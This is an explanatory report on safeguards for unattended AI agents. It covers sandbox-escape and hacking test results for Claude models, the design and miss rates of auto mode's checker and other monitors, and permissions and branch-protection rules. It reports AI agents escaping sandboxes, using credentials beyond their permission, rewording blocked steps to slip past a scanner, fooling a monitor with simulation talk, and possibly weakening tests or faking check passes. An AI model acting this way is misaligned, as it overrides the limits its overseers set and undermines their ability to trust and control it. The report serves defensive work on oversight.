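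Suppose a run of 1,000 actions includes eight irreversible ones, and the agent asks a question before 100 of the actions. If its questions are unrelated to whether an action is irreversible, they will precede an average of 0.8 of the eight. Asking twice as often would raise that only to 1.6, and the user would have 200 questions to answer. It would be useful to know how many of the irreversible actions came after a question, but Anthropic's figures do not include this count.

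How often an agent stops also depends on what its developer rewards. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One trained on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The other trained without those tasks and lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 more willing to overstep.

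### Do newer models behave better?

After its agents attacked real companies during tests, Anthropic simulated similar situations. In one simulation, an automated tester gave the model a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. In another, the model could not finish an ordinary coding task without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside. A dash in the table means the sources give no figure.

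| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in the coding tasks | Used outside credentials or files in the November test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | – | – | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3.3% |
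| Mythos 5.2 | – | – | 3.1% |

Models have improved a lot since Mythos 5, but unevenly. Opus 5 did worse in the hacking exercise than the older Opus 4.6. A good score in one test is also weak evidence of a good score in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in one sandbox test, but it used outside credentials or files in 21% of the scenarios in the other.

The results were similarly uneven when Anthropic replayed the real incidents, placing newer models at the point where each original model was about to do something harmful. Opus 5 held back every time in Mythos 5's position, but almost never in the unreleased research model's.

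The absolute rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary work, because the tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the tasks had no legitimate solution. In its safety report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model replies it monitored. Even at 0.01%, about 10% of runs with 1,000 replies would include at least one such action if the risk in each reply were independent of the others.

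The models often suspect that they are in a test, which makes the results harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real work. Suspicion could also make a model act more harmfully in a test than it otherwise would. In the hacking exercise, every run with a severely harmful action involved a model that correctly believed the situation was fake in some way. Such a model might be more careful with real systems if it recognised them, but Mythos 5 had failed to treat real systems as real during the original incident.

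### Can better behaviour replace outside limits?

There is a good case for relying more on the model as it improves. Outside limits cover only the situations somebody foresaw, while a model that understands a rule's purpose can apply it to others. Training can also help. Anthropic continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

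Even a perfectly obedient model cannot follow a rule that has dropped out of its context, or correct a false statement from its operator that it has no way to check. A low failure rate in tests also does not establish how a model will behave over thousands of real runs, especially if the model can tell tests from real runs.

Anthropic argues that Claude should behave well when other layers of protection fail. Those layers should also hold when Claude behaves badly. But they are not fully independent of a model's behaviour, because a persistent agent may look for gaps in the software meant to contain it, as OpenAI's model did for an hour. A model that gives up when blocked makes a sandbox more effective, which is a strong reason to want better behaviour even where outside limits exist.

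The evidence favours never relying on the model's restraint alone. Written instructions are adequate for preferences and for mistakes that someone can easily undo. If a single violation would do serious harm, software outside the model should enforce the limit. Stopping a run should not depend on the model's restraint either. Yue's messages worked only if the agent obeyed them, so ending the program on her computer was a more reliable way to stop it. Anyone who leaves an agent working overnight needs a way to end the program remotely.

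## Can a second AI model watch the first?

A second AI model can review an agent's actions at any hour and block a bad one before it runs. Developers call a model or program in this role a monitor. Some monitors judge each action as it comes up, while others read the whole run as it happens or afterwards. A monitor doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge an action, and it may not have access to the fact that makes the action dangerous.

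### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode first applies fixed rules, which allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and commands that the user has already permitted with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad user rules, such as one that allows every Python command. The fixed rules also let the agent edit files inside the project folder, since version control makes those edits easy to review later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a second model, the checker.

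The checker first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it says yes, the action runs. If it says no, the checker reasons through the same material before making a final decision. In tests by Anthropic, the quick check alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would make long tasks very frustrating. Adding the slower check cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

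The checker has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover mass deletion, switching off logs and searching for usable credentials, as the PocketOS agent did. The checker also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, and it is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of branches from a shared server. Anthropic later added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the checker should block even if the user asks for them.

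The checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the step. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent. When Anthropic put the explanations and results back in, the checker missed more overreaching actions. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

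This design leaves the checker without some useful facts. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. By August, Anthropic had supplied a few of the missing facts. The checker now sees which unsaved changes to a project are at risk before a command that could discard them, and whether the destination is public before an upload of code.

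The checker also relies on a list of trusted systems. By default, the list includes only the repository the agent is working in, but users can add other systems, such as their company's cloud storage. If a team mistakes a live system for a test copy and adds it to the list, the checker's decisions will be based on the same mistake.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands control back to a person, or ends the run if there is no user interface.

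Long runs often involve several agents. When one agent delegates work to another, the second treats the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, so even an unauthorised task looks approved. Auto mode checks the instructions before the work starts and can refuse them. It also checks the second agent's actions when the results come back, but then it only attaches a warning.

### How often the checker is wrong

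The 0.4% figure comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions in early 2026. The 17% figure is much less certain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the checker missed about nine. The statistical uncertainty alone ranges from roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the sample excludes any overreach that nobody noticed.

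In Anthropic's August experiment, the checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), far more than the human testers did. Its block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. But these commands were clearly dangerous, so the result doesn't show that the checker had improved since the earlier test on 52 subtler actions.

In this experiment, adding a human reviewer to the checker would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught just six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. People might do better if the checker handled the routine requests and left them only a few to read, but the experiment didn't test that.

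Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks, which makes it less likely that the company had merely patched known examples. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

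An independent test in April 2026 produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out leftover files. Each prompt made the goal clear but left open which items the user meant, how much the action could affect or how risky it was. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

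Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the checker because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows automatically. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises the paper, auto mode stopped 27 unauthorised actions and missed 115. Together with the paper's percentages, these counts imply that 51 of the 115 were file edits that skipped the check, and that the checker examined and allowed the other 64. Those 51 edits were 36% of all the unauthorised actions, and even a perfect checker would have missed them.

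Auto mode allows these edits because version control can reverse them, but version control can't reverse what another program does after reading the edited file. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, when the task was to clear out leftover files. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. The DataTalks.Club loss involved a similar file.

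The file edits explain only part of the gap. The checker still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it did examine. It also blocked 31.9% of the safe ones, so on these tasks it did no better than chance and was slightly more likely to block a safe action than an unauthorised one.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they tested a very different kind of work. Their prompts focused on cases where permission was unclear, which is also where Anthropic found most of its checker's mistakes. People might disagree about some of these cases too, so the 81% partly depends on how the researchers judged them. Anthropic has also changed the checker since April. The test is still a good reason to give precise instructions before an unattended run. For example, "Delete my local branches that are already merged" defines what the agent may delete much more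 clearly than "clean up the branches".

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, also leaves many actions unchecked. It examines an action only when the agent asks to go outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review examined the other 720 and refused seven. In a separate test, it caught 90.3% of artificial overreaching requests, but that figure excludes anything an agent does inside the sandbox. An agent can therefore delete the only copy of someone's work without review if that copy is in the sandbox. The paper also reports that some requests could mislead the reviewer, and it warns against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee.

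### Commands that hide their effects

Sometimes a checker sees a command but can't tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for deleting files that a program can easily rebuild. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so it might remove only temporary files in one project but erase the source code and its history in another.

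The researchers built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the checker, so they tested the design but not the checker that Anthropic uses. The agent damaged the file in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks.

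They then replaced auto mode's check with their own system, Caper, and kept the same agent and checker model. Caper runs each command in a sandbox after saving a snapshot, and gives the checker a short report of what changed. If the checker rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm to 6.9%, and the checker blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins.

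In a related experiment, the checker also kept harm low when it had to predict a command's effects, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% when it saw the real effects. Running the commands first added about half a second per allowed command, which hardly matters in an overnight run.

This method protects only what the snapshot can restore. Caper switches off the network during the trial because it can't take back a message or undo a change on someone else's server. At PocketOS, a trial run would have shown that the agent tried to contact Railway, but not that the storage volume held the live data.

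### What the error rates mean over a long run

Small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose an agent makes five dangerous attempts, and the checker has an independent 89% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. At the earlier catch rate of 83%, it is about 61%.

False blocks add up too. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, it will block about 20 in a run with 5,000 checked actions. Twenty blocks are enough to end an unattended run, so if the false blocks were independent, slightly more than half of such runs would reach the limit even though the agent had done nothing wrong. Someone who starts a long job in the evening may find in the morning that it stopped halfway.

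But independence is doubtful, because the five dangerous attempts may all be versions of the same action. A checker that misunderstands the first will probably misunderstand the rest. In the extreme case, it catches all five or none, so the chance that any get through falls to 11%, but if one does, all five do. Retries can also make things worse, because the agent learns why the checker blocked its last attempt and can adjust the next one.

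Anthropic found signs of such clustering when it tested auto mode on the records of three of its cybersecurity incidents. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, but only 7% in the research model's run. Some of the actions were harmless, so these percentages aren't catch rates. Anthropic suspects the research model's run looked too much like a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode instructs its checker to allow.

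The limit on blocks matters a great deal. If blocks had come at random at those rates, the Mythos 5 run would have reached three in a row after about seven actions, and the Opus 4.7 run after about 11. The research model's run would have taken nearly 290 actions to reach 20 total blocks.

The models also reacted differently to being blocked. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried simple variations of the blocked action, and the checker blocked those too. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely continued its attack after a block, but the checker seldom blocked it.

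### Watching the whole run

Auto mode's checker has access to earlier tool calls, but it evaluates one action at a time. An agent can therefore do something forbidden through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI saw this when its long-running model reworked a blocked step into a form that the security scanner didn't recognise. It concluded that a monitor also has to evaluate what the whole sequence of actions is leading to.

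OpenAI built a monitor that watches each run in progress for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who then examines the run and decides whether to continue. The pause is especially useful overnight, because the agent can't do further damage before someone reads the alert. However, a false alarm could stop work for the rest of the night. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

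To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It didn't publish the catch rate or the number of false alarms. The model also didn't always repeat its original behaviour, which makes the comparison less exact.

One of the supposedly minor misses is worrying because it was harmless only by luck. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. On a live server, the same command could have caused an outage. In another miss, the model had no good reason to connect to the user's other machines and try to reach colleagues' machines, but it did both. An agent with the wrong credentials could do serious harm that way.

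Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI described further monitor tests in October 2026, including cases where agents tried to evade or disable the monitors.

### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested several other monitors on its three incidents. Its classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three runs almost immediately, because the prompts described a hacking exercise. These classifiers are designed to stop users from carrying out attacks, so they would probably not help with an agent that deletes the wrong database during ordinary work. New monitors designed to stop sandbox escapes also caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic introduced its live monitoring after the first three incidents were discovered, so this test is weaker than one on unfamiliar cases.

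The results were less reassuring for a monitor that reviews records after the fact and, unlike auto mode's checker, also receives the model's written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed only the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

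However, removing the reasoning isn't always better. In the research model's run, the monitor detected the problem only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions alone didn't make the harm clear. In the Opus 4.7 attack, the monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was included.

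Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would therefore have flagged all three incidents. This costs more and would probably raise more false alarms, but that seems acceptable when an agent has access to live systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, so developers may also need several kinds of evidence.

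A monitor that reads the record afterwards can't prevent the first harm, but it can help people detect it sooner if someone acts on its warning. A monitor that could pause the run would have stopped the agents at the time of OpenAI's June alert, while staff worked out what was happening.

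## What do permissions and isolation prevent?

Permissions apply even if the agent has lost its instructions or ignores them. Unlike monitoring, they don't depend on anyone judging during the run whether an action is dangerous.

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principles behind such limits in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists eight rules for designing secure systems. Universities still teach these rules (Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). Least privilege gives every program and user only the access needed for the job. It was meant mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even where nobody expects an attack. Denial by default means the system refuses any request that no rule allows. Separation of privilege requires two keys for an important action, as a bank safe-deposit box does. Different people or programs hold the keys,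 so a single mistake or deception isn't enough to authorize the action.

Denial by default also makes mistakes easier to notice, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out. If someone forgets to allow a folder that the agent needs, the job fails and they fix the rule, though an unattended run may waste a night's work. If the system allows everything by default and someone forgets to block access to the live database, the agent works normally and nobody learns of the mistake, so an unattended run may destroy the database.

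### Why the limits don't depend on the agent's intentions

An agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable the agent becomes, as *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues. But the agent may find a different credential. In a test described in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an agent found eight of nine credentials planted in a repository, even when its prompt didn't mention credentials.

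What an agent can do therefore depends on every credential within its reach. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets of actions that each of these credentials permits, and let N be the set of actions that the network allows the agent to attempt. The actions open to the agent are then:

R = N ∩ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

Adding a credential can enlarge R but never shrink it, so narrow tokens give no protection if the agent also holds a broad one that the network lets it use.

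The formula leaves out services that require no credential and flaws in the software that enforces the rules, like those OpenAI's test agents exploited. In its interim advice of 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that agents may discover weaknesses in their own controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also advises organisations to count keys, authorisations and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius, which is everything a single mistaken action could damage.

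### What each control stops

An agent that works under its owner's account can do whatever the owner can, including things unrelated to the task. If the agent has a separate identity, the owner can give it less access, identify its actions in the logs, and disable it without locking anyone else out. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, only 36% said their organisation gave agents a dedicated identity, while 43% said it used shared accounts and 31% said it let agents act as a human user (Help Net Security, *Who owns AI agent access?*, 2026). Some organisations did more than one of these. The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells access controls for agents (ITPro, *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*).

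Narrow credentials limit which systems an agent can use and what it can do there. If credentials also expire quickly, a leaked or forgotten one is dangerous for less time, but expiry may not end a session that is already open. In a survey by the security vendor Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended. Some could revoke a credential at once but needed longer to end the session, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). The joint guidance from CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and four other agencies warns against checking permissions only at start-up, because the system may then act on an approval that no longer applies.

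Expiring credentials can also cause failures. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), a network administrator blames a major outage on an agent that was using an expired credential. The company barely logged accounts like the agent's, so finding the cause took a long time. For an overnight job, the credential should last slightly longer than the run, and somebody should get an alert if it expires early.

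Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or overwriting data, but the agent can still disclose what it reads or use the wrong data. In the same article, an IT manager describes an agent whose overly broad permissions let it pull data from the wrong system, which led to inaccurate reports. A credential limited to reading the relevant tables would have been safer.

Keeping the staging environment (a test copy) separate from production (the live system) protects customers from commands meant for staging. The credentials have to be separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token its agent found there also worked in production.

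A sandbox that blocks outbound traffic by default prevents the agent from reaching any address nobody has approved. NVIDIA's security testers consider this mandatory because it stops an agent from sending data to arbitrary sites or giving an attacker remote control of the machine, unless there is a further flaw to exploit.

However, agents can get out through an approved service, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service. The NCSC suggests using either a list of approved addresses or a proxy that filters requests according to the service behind each address. Such a proxy could have let the agents download packages but not upload files. Blocking uploads would have shut down the message board, but perhaps not the route to the internet.

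A deletion lock prevents a resource from being deleted until someone removes the lock. It stops a single mistaken command, but an agent with administrative rights can remove the lock first. Grigorev identified this weakness after the DataTalks.Club loss. If removing the lock requires a second credential that only a person holds, the agent cannot delete the resource on its own.

Backups limit the loss when other safeguards fail, provided the agent's credentials don't give access to them. A company that keeps daily backups in a separate account loses at most about a day of data to a deletion. Slow corruption is harder to recover from. If the company keeps backups for seven days and nobody notices the damage for ten, every remaining copy contains it. The company should keep backups for longer than damage is likely to go unnoticed.

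Logs need similar protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. In one of their invented scenarios, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs because a user asked it to "clean up". It could do this only because it had write access to almost every file.

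### An example: testing a change to a database

Suppose a company stores each customer's address in one database column and wants to split it into street, city and postcode. It asks an agent to test the change overnight. Before the run, a separate program makes a temporary copy of the database and replaces the real customer details with invented ones. The harness handles the connection to the model from outside the sandbox, so the agent's commands need very little network access.

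| Resource | What the agent may do | Failure this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Project code | Read it, and write in one working folder | Changing the version that customers use |
| Temporary database | Anything, including deleting tables | None, because the test requires this freedom |
| Live database | Nothing | Running the test on real data |
| Backups and logs | Nothing | Destroying the means of recovery or altering the record |
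| Network | Connect to the temporary database only | Sending data out or reaching other systems |
| Credentials | Use one password for the temporary database, valid for ten hours | Using the access after the job is over |
| Account settings | Nothing | Granting itself more access |

Under these rules, the agent could delete every table it can reach and the company would lose only a disposable copy. Because the agent's access outside the sandbox is strictly limited, it can work on that copy without approval prompts, which saves time.

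Suppose a failed test leaves the temporary database unusable, so the agent needs a fresh copy for each attempt. An engineer adds the hosting company's management service to the list of approved addresses and gives the agent an existing token for that service. The engineer wants the agent to create temporary databases, but the token covers the whole account.

The agent still has no password for the live database, but it can now tell the hosting company to delete the disk that holds the database. If the backups and network rules belong to the same account, it can delete the backups and open the network too. It may also be able to remove deletion locks and issue itself new credentials. One token has removed most of the protections in the table, although nobody changed the database permissions and the engineer had a sensible reason for each step.

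A safer solution is to keep the token in a small program outside the sandbox that can only replace the temporary database with a fresh copy. The agent can call this program but can't choose which database it affects. That adds a single harmless action to R. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits at this level of detail. It advises developers to restrict the details of each request, the amount of data returned and the authority an agent can pass to another agent, as well as which tools the agent has.

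### What correct permissions can't prevent

A permitted action can still be wrong. In the example, the invented addresses might all be neatly formatted, while some real ones have a flat number in an unusual place. The agent's test succeeds, the engineers apply the change to the live database, and hundreds of customers' addresses lose their flat numbers. Permissions do not prevent this error, because the agent does only what the company has allowed.

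*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) explains this as a mismatch between the outcome people want when they authorise a task and permissions, which apply to single operations. A long series of permitted operations can therefore produce an outcome that nobody authorised.

Huang's example is an Amazon coding tool that decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a 13-hour outage. Engineers had authorised it to help with code, not to judge whether deleting a live environment was the right repair. But a credential without the right to delete that environment would have stopped the tool, so the case also supports narrower permissions. The invoice leak that Hossain and colleagues describe is a better example because each operation looks acceptable by itself.

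Limits on totals can close part of the gap. For example, a company can let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 but no more than $500 a day, which caps the daily loss even if every refund is a mistake. Huang also cites a Google DeepMind proposal to delegate a task only if software can verify the outcome. This rule suits the database test, where a program can compare every old address with the new columns. But it would rule out much of what people want from agents, such as tidying an inbox, where only the owner can judge the result.

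### Why permissions get wider

Excess access was common before AI agents. The 2026 paper *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed. The paper explains that excess access persists because the people and programs that hold it seldom use it. Agents may be more likely to use it, since they may look for other ways to complete a task.

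Narrow rules take time to write and maintain. In the January survey, 43% of organisations needed one to ten days of engineering work to set up a typical agent's credentials. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* points out that fixed rules can also deny something the job requires while allowing access to unrelated sensitive data. It proposes training the model to use less privilege, but that again relies on the model's behaviour. When a rule blocks a job at midnight, the quickest fix is to allow much more than the job needs, and few people narrow the rule afterwards.

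Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. This share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent of users allowed any command, and 43% had Python-style rules that allow nearly everything. If all these percentages refer to active users, these two groups made up about 97% of the people who wrote a rule.

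In Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of these may have been safe, because a developer can reasonably skip the checks in a disposable sandbox that contains nothing valuable, but the figures don't show how many sessions ran in one. Anthropic published them to promote auto mode, which ignores the broadest permission rules. But those rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode, so a rule the user has forgotten is a latent configuration error.

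Larger organisations also put off setting limits. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself were among the most common choices.

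Illumio benefits if companies conclude they need more restrictions, and the ranking depends on how the survey worded the options. Illumio's explanation is still plausible. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president there, says companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to tighten its access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He suggests starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm the company most, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and blocking everything else.

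Automation might make narrow permissions easier to set up. Companies usually grant people access by role because nobody has time to change it for every task. An agent's task already exists as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes that this is feasible. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a vague task, or one that an attacker has manipulated, can produce permissions that are too broad. A person should therefore check the permissions before a long run on important systems.

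### Agents that nobody uses any more

Agents often keep their access after the work it was for has ended. Arrakis Security, which sells protection for AI agents, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections.

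The 76% overstates how many agents were abandoned, because some run only once a month or once a quarter. The 44% that had not run for 180 days is a better guide, since a quarterly agent would have run in that time. Arrakis's customers may also differ from other companies, but Token Security, another vendor, found a similar problem. Of the chatbots with access to tools that it studied, 65.4% had never run, and their credentials still worked. Its chief executive says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026) that business users often create these agents as quick experiments, which makes it unclear who should remove them.

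A dormant agent can still do damage if something starts it again. About a quarter of Arrakis's dormant agents would start in response to an unverified request from outside the company. If that quarter refers to the 76%, about 19% of all enabled agents were both dormant and open to such requests. Nobody would expect a run like this, so probably nobody would be watching it. If every credential had an expiry date, even a forgotten agent would eventually lose its access. In Arrakis's sample, 19% of agents had keys in their configuration that never expired.

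### Testing permissions from the agent's position

Permissions are themselves configuration, so they can differ from what the people responsible believe, and testing them is more reliable than trusting that belief. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence. In that survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it. In the Aembit survey, by contrast, 74% said that agents often receive more access than necessary. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, or people may trust their own agents more than agents in general.

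An ordinary trial run won't reveal excess access, because the agent can finish its job without using that access. A test for excess access has to attempt actions that should be blocked. It also has to run under the agent's own identity, in the same sandbox and on the same network, because an administrator testing from their own laptop uses different credentials and a different connection. Checking the settings page isn't enough either, because it shows only the rules that someone wrote, which may not cover everything the agent can do.

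For the database job, the tester could try to open an outside website, log in to the live database, create a new credential, and ask the hosting company to delete an empty disk created for the test. All these attempts should fail. The tester could also search every readable file for tokens, which should turn up only the temporary password. The tester should then confirm that the agent can still use the temporary database, because a broken network connection would also make the attempts fail.

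Such a test covers only the routes someone thinks to try, so it can miss unknown software flaws like those at OpenAI. Its result is also valid only until the configuration changes. In the database example, the original setup would have passed, but the engineer's new token would have invalidated that result the same evening.

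## What does branch protection prevent?

Much of what an agent produces overnight is code, which a person can review before it affects anyone else. Branch protection, which teams usually apply to the main branch, enforces that review.

### What each rule does

GitHub's *About protected branches* and GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, which covers an alternative version of the same feature, describe these rules:

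- **Changes only through a pull request.** Nobody can push changes (send them) straight to the branch. By itself, this rule doesn't require anyone to approve the pull request.
- **Required approvals.** A set number of people with write access, meaning the right to change the repository, must approve before anyone can merge.
- **Renewed approval.** If someone changes the pull request after approval, the approval lapses. A related option requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest changes.
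- **Code-owner review.** The project names owners for particular files, and one of them must approve any change to those files.
- **Required status checks.** Automated tests must finish with an acceptable result before anyone can merge.
- **No force-pushes or deletion.** A force-push replaces a branch's history and can remove other people's work from it.

GitHub blocks force-pushes and deletion by default on every protected branch. Someone has to turn on the other rules.

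### Why this suits unattended work

With branch protection, an agent can edit, test and start again all night on its own branch. In the morning, a person reviews all the changed lines and test results together and makes one decision, whether to merge the branch. The agent isn't waiting for an answer during the review.

Late detection also does much less harm. A mistake on an unmerged branch doesn't affect the people who use the main version, so it matters little whether someone finds it after ten minutes or ten hours. If the reviewer misses it too, the team can restore the previous version from the project's history, but that doesn't undo what the faulty code did in the meantime, such as sending customers the wrong bill.

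### An example: six things an agent might try

Suppose an agent has its own account with write access to a repository but no administrative rights. The team has turned on all the rules above for the main branch and named an owner for the tests and for the workflow files, which tell GitHub what to run automatically, such as tests or a release.

| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
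| Push a change straight to main | Blocked | Main accepts changes only through an approved pull request |
| Rewrite main's history | Blocked | GitHub refuses force-pushes to main |
| Merge its own work | Blocked until someone else approves | Authors can't approve their own pull requests |
| Weaken a test so that faulty code passes | Succeeds on the agent's branch | The tests' owner must approve before the change reaches main |
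| Edit a workflow file | Succeeds on the agent's branch | The file's owner must approve before the change reaches main |
| Delete a colleague's branch | Succeeds | The rules cover only main |

Whether the third attempt succeeds depends on the approval rule. If the team required a pull request but no approvals, the agent could merge its own work as soon as the tests passed. A second agent with its own user account and write access could also supply a missing approval. If a reviewer who asked for changes is away, anyone with write access, including the agent, can dismiss that review unless the team has restricted who may do so.

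Weakening a test works because GitHub runs the version of the test in the pull request. The agent might not need to edit the test, because GitHub lets anyone with write access set the result of any check, so the agent could report a pass for a test that never ran. The team can prevent this by naming the app that must supply the result. An edited workflow could still produce a false pass through that app, so both the workflow files and the tests need an owner.

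The workflow edit is the most dangerous of the six. GitHub warns that workflows can have access to secrets, which might include the password for a live server. If the repository runs workflows on every push, the edited file can run before anyone reviews it at the merge. A separate rule can block any push that changes chosen files, but GitHub lists it only for private and internal repositories on its Team plan.

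### How the protection itself is misconfigured

By default, branch protection rules don't apply to administrators. The "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" option removes this exemption, but administrators can still edit or delete the rules. An unattended agent therefore shouldn't have administrative rights.

An agent often works under its owner's account, which gives it the owner's permissions. It may then be able to push straight to main despite the branch protection rules. GitHub also treats the owner as the author of the agent's pull requests, so the owner can't approve them. On a one-person project, the obvious workaround is to stop requiring approval. Giving the agent a separate account with write access solves both problems.

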